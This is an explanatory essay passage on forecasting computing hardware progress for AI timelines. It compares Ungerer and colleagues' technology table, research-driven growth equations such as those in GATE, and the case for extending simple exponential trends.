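Forecasters can describe what a technology would change even when they can't predict when it will arrive. Ungerer and colleagues call their European supercomputing report a "vision" rather than a "roadmap", partly because it is hard to predict timing so far ahead. In one chapter, they consider which basic assumptions of computer design would no longer hold if each technology matured.

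| If this matures | Then this changes | Work that gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Graphene, nanotube or diamond transistors | Chips can run at much higher frequencies without overheating | Programs whose steps must run in order |
| Fast optical connections | Distant memory becomes nearly as quick to reach as local memory | Work spread over many chips |
| Computing in or near memory | Less data has to move to the processor | Programs that handle large amounts of data |
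| Neuromorphic chips | Special processors run neural networks on little energy | Vision, hearing and control of movement |
| Quantum computers | Special processors solve a few hard problems | Code-breaking, search and some scientific problems |

A forecaster of AI can use a table like this to discard technologies whose success would barely affect the forecast. A working quantum computer, for example, should hardly change a forecast of how quickly data centres can train neural networks. Optical connections would matter more, even though they do no arithmetic. The forecaster can then attach a probability and a date to each remaining row and revise one row at a time as results come in.

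Ungerer and colleagues also suggest designing software and systems that could carry over to rival technologies, in case one of those wins instead. But they return to the continuation assumption when they discuss the new transistor materials. They acknowledge that research on the materials is far from production and that the costs are unknown, then say we may assume that in 10 to 20 years the materials will have matured "or other such technologies will be discovered". A careful conditional roadmap would also need to estimate how likely its conditions are to be met.

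### Models that pay for progress

In an exponential trend, progress arrives with time, whether or not anybody pays for it. Economists instead often make it depend on research. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could automate the economy, tracks the number of operations per year that a dollar of hardware can perform, and makes that number rise with investment in research and development. A common equation for models of this kind is

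Growth per year = a · R^λ · H^(−β)

R is research effort and H is the current level of technology. A larger λ means extra research helps more, and a larger β means ideas more quickly become harder to find. The constant a sets the scale. If research effort grows at a steady rate, technology eventually grows at λ/β times that rate.

For chips, the figures from Bloom and colleagues imply that transistor counts grow about five times as fast as research. If that ratio holds and research grows by only 3% a year, growth in transistor counts would slow from 35% a year to about 15%, a doubling every four and a half years. If research grows by only 1% a year, it would slow to about 5%, a doubling every 13 years.

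Unlike a plain trend, this approach lets a forecaster ask what would happen if AI companies' profits paid for far more chip research, or if a fall in sales reduced that research. Davidson's extension of Cotra's model treats hardware progress in a similar way. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, GATE's median settings give 2034 as the arrival date for artificial general intelligence. Over such a short period, GATE's treatment of successor technologies makes little difference.

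The continuation assumption matters a great deal over fifty years, and using a research equation doesn't remove it. Unless the modeller adds a ceiling or a change of technology, the equation applies the same β to silicon and to everything after it. The model then assumes that a steady rise in research difficulty will continue, rather than a steady fall in price. But a successor to silicon could make ideas easier to find for a while, or it could require decades of research before H rises at all.

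### The case for the simple trend

Every improvement so far has added numbers that somebody has to guess, and more detail can make a forecast worse. Lafond and colleagues note that fitting more than one number to each technology often makes forecasts less accurate when the records are as short as most of theirs. Farmer and Lafond used the same correction for clustered good and bad years in every technology. They thought the true values probably differed, but they had too little data to estimate each one reliably. Experts with detailed knowledge can also be wrong for a long time. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power that were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

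In a recent example from AI forecasting, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* uses data to support only some of its settings and describes the rest as "intuitive guesses". Changes to the model delayed its median date for automated coding by three to five years, a larger shift than new evidence had caused. Lifland then added about another year and a half, mainly to account for unknown errors and possible shortages of training data. Eleven months later, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts sharply earlier, to 2027. The simple trend would have avoided these swings, but it would also have left out the effect of AI on research that led them to change their minds.

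The same team thinks that extending measured trends has probably worked better in the past than intuition alone. The hindcasts support this for periods of up to about 20 years, but there is little evidence to test it over fifty years. Extending a simple trend also involves more guesswork than it seems to, because the forecaster chooses which years and which kind of computing to measure, and in effect assumes a 100% probability that a successor technology will arrive in time.

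A forecaster can decide which details to add to the assumption by comparing their effect with the trend's existing error. With 20 years of data and a doubling time of 2.5 years, a fifty-year forecast is typically off by a factor of 75. A ten-year gap before the successor technology arrives changes the result by a factor of 16, so the forecaster loses little by leaving it out. A permanent stall after 15 years changes it by a factor of 16,000, so it needs its own scenario.
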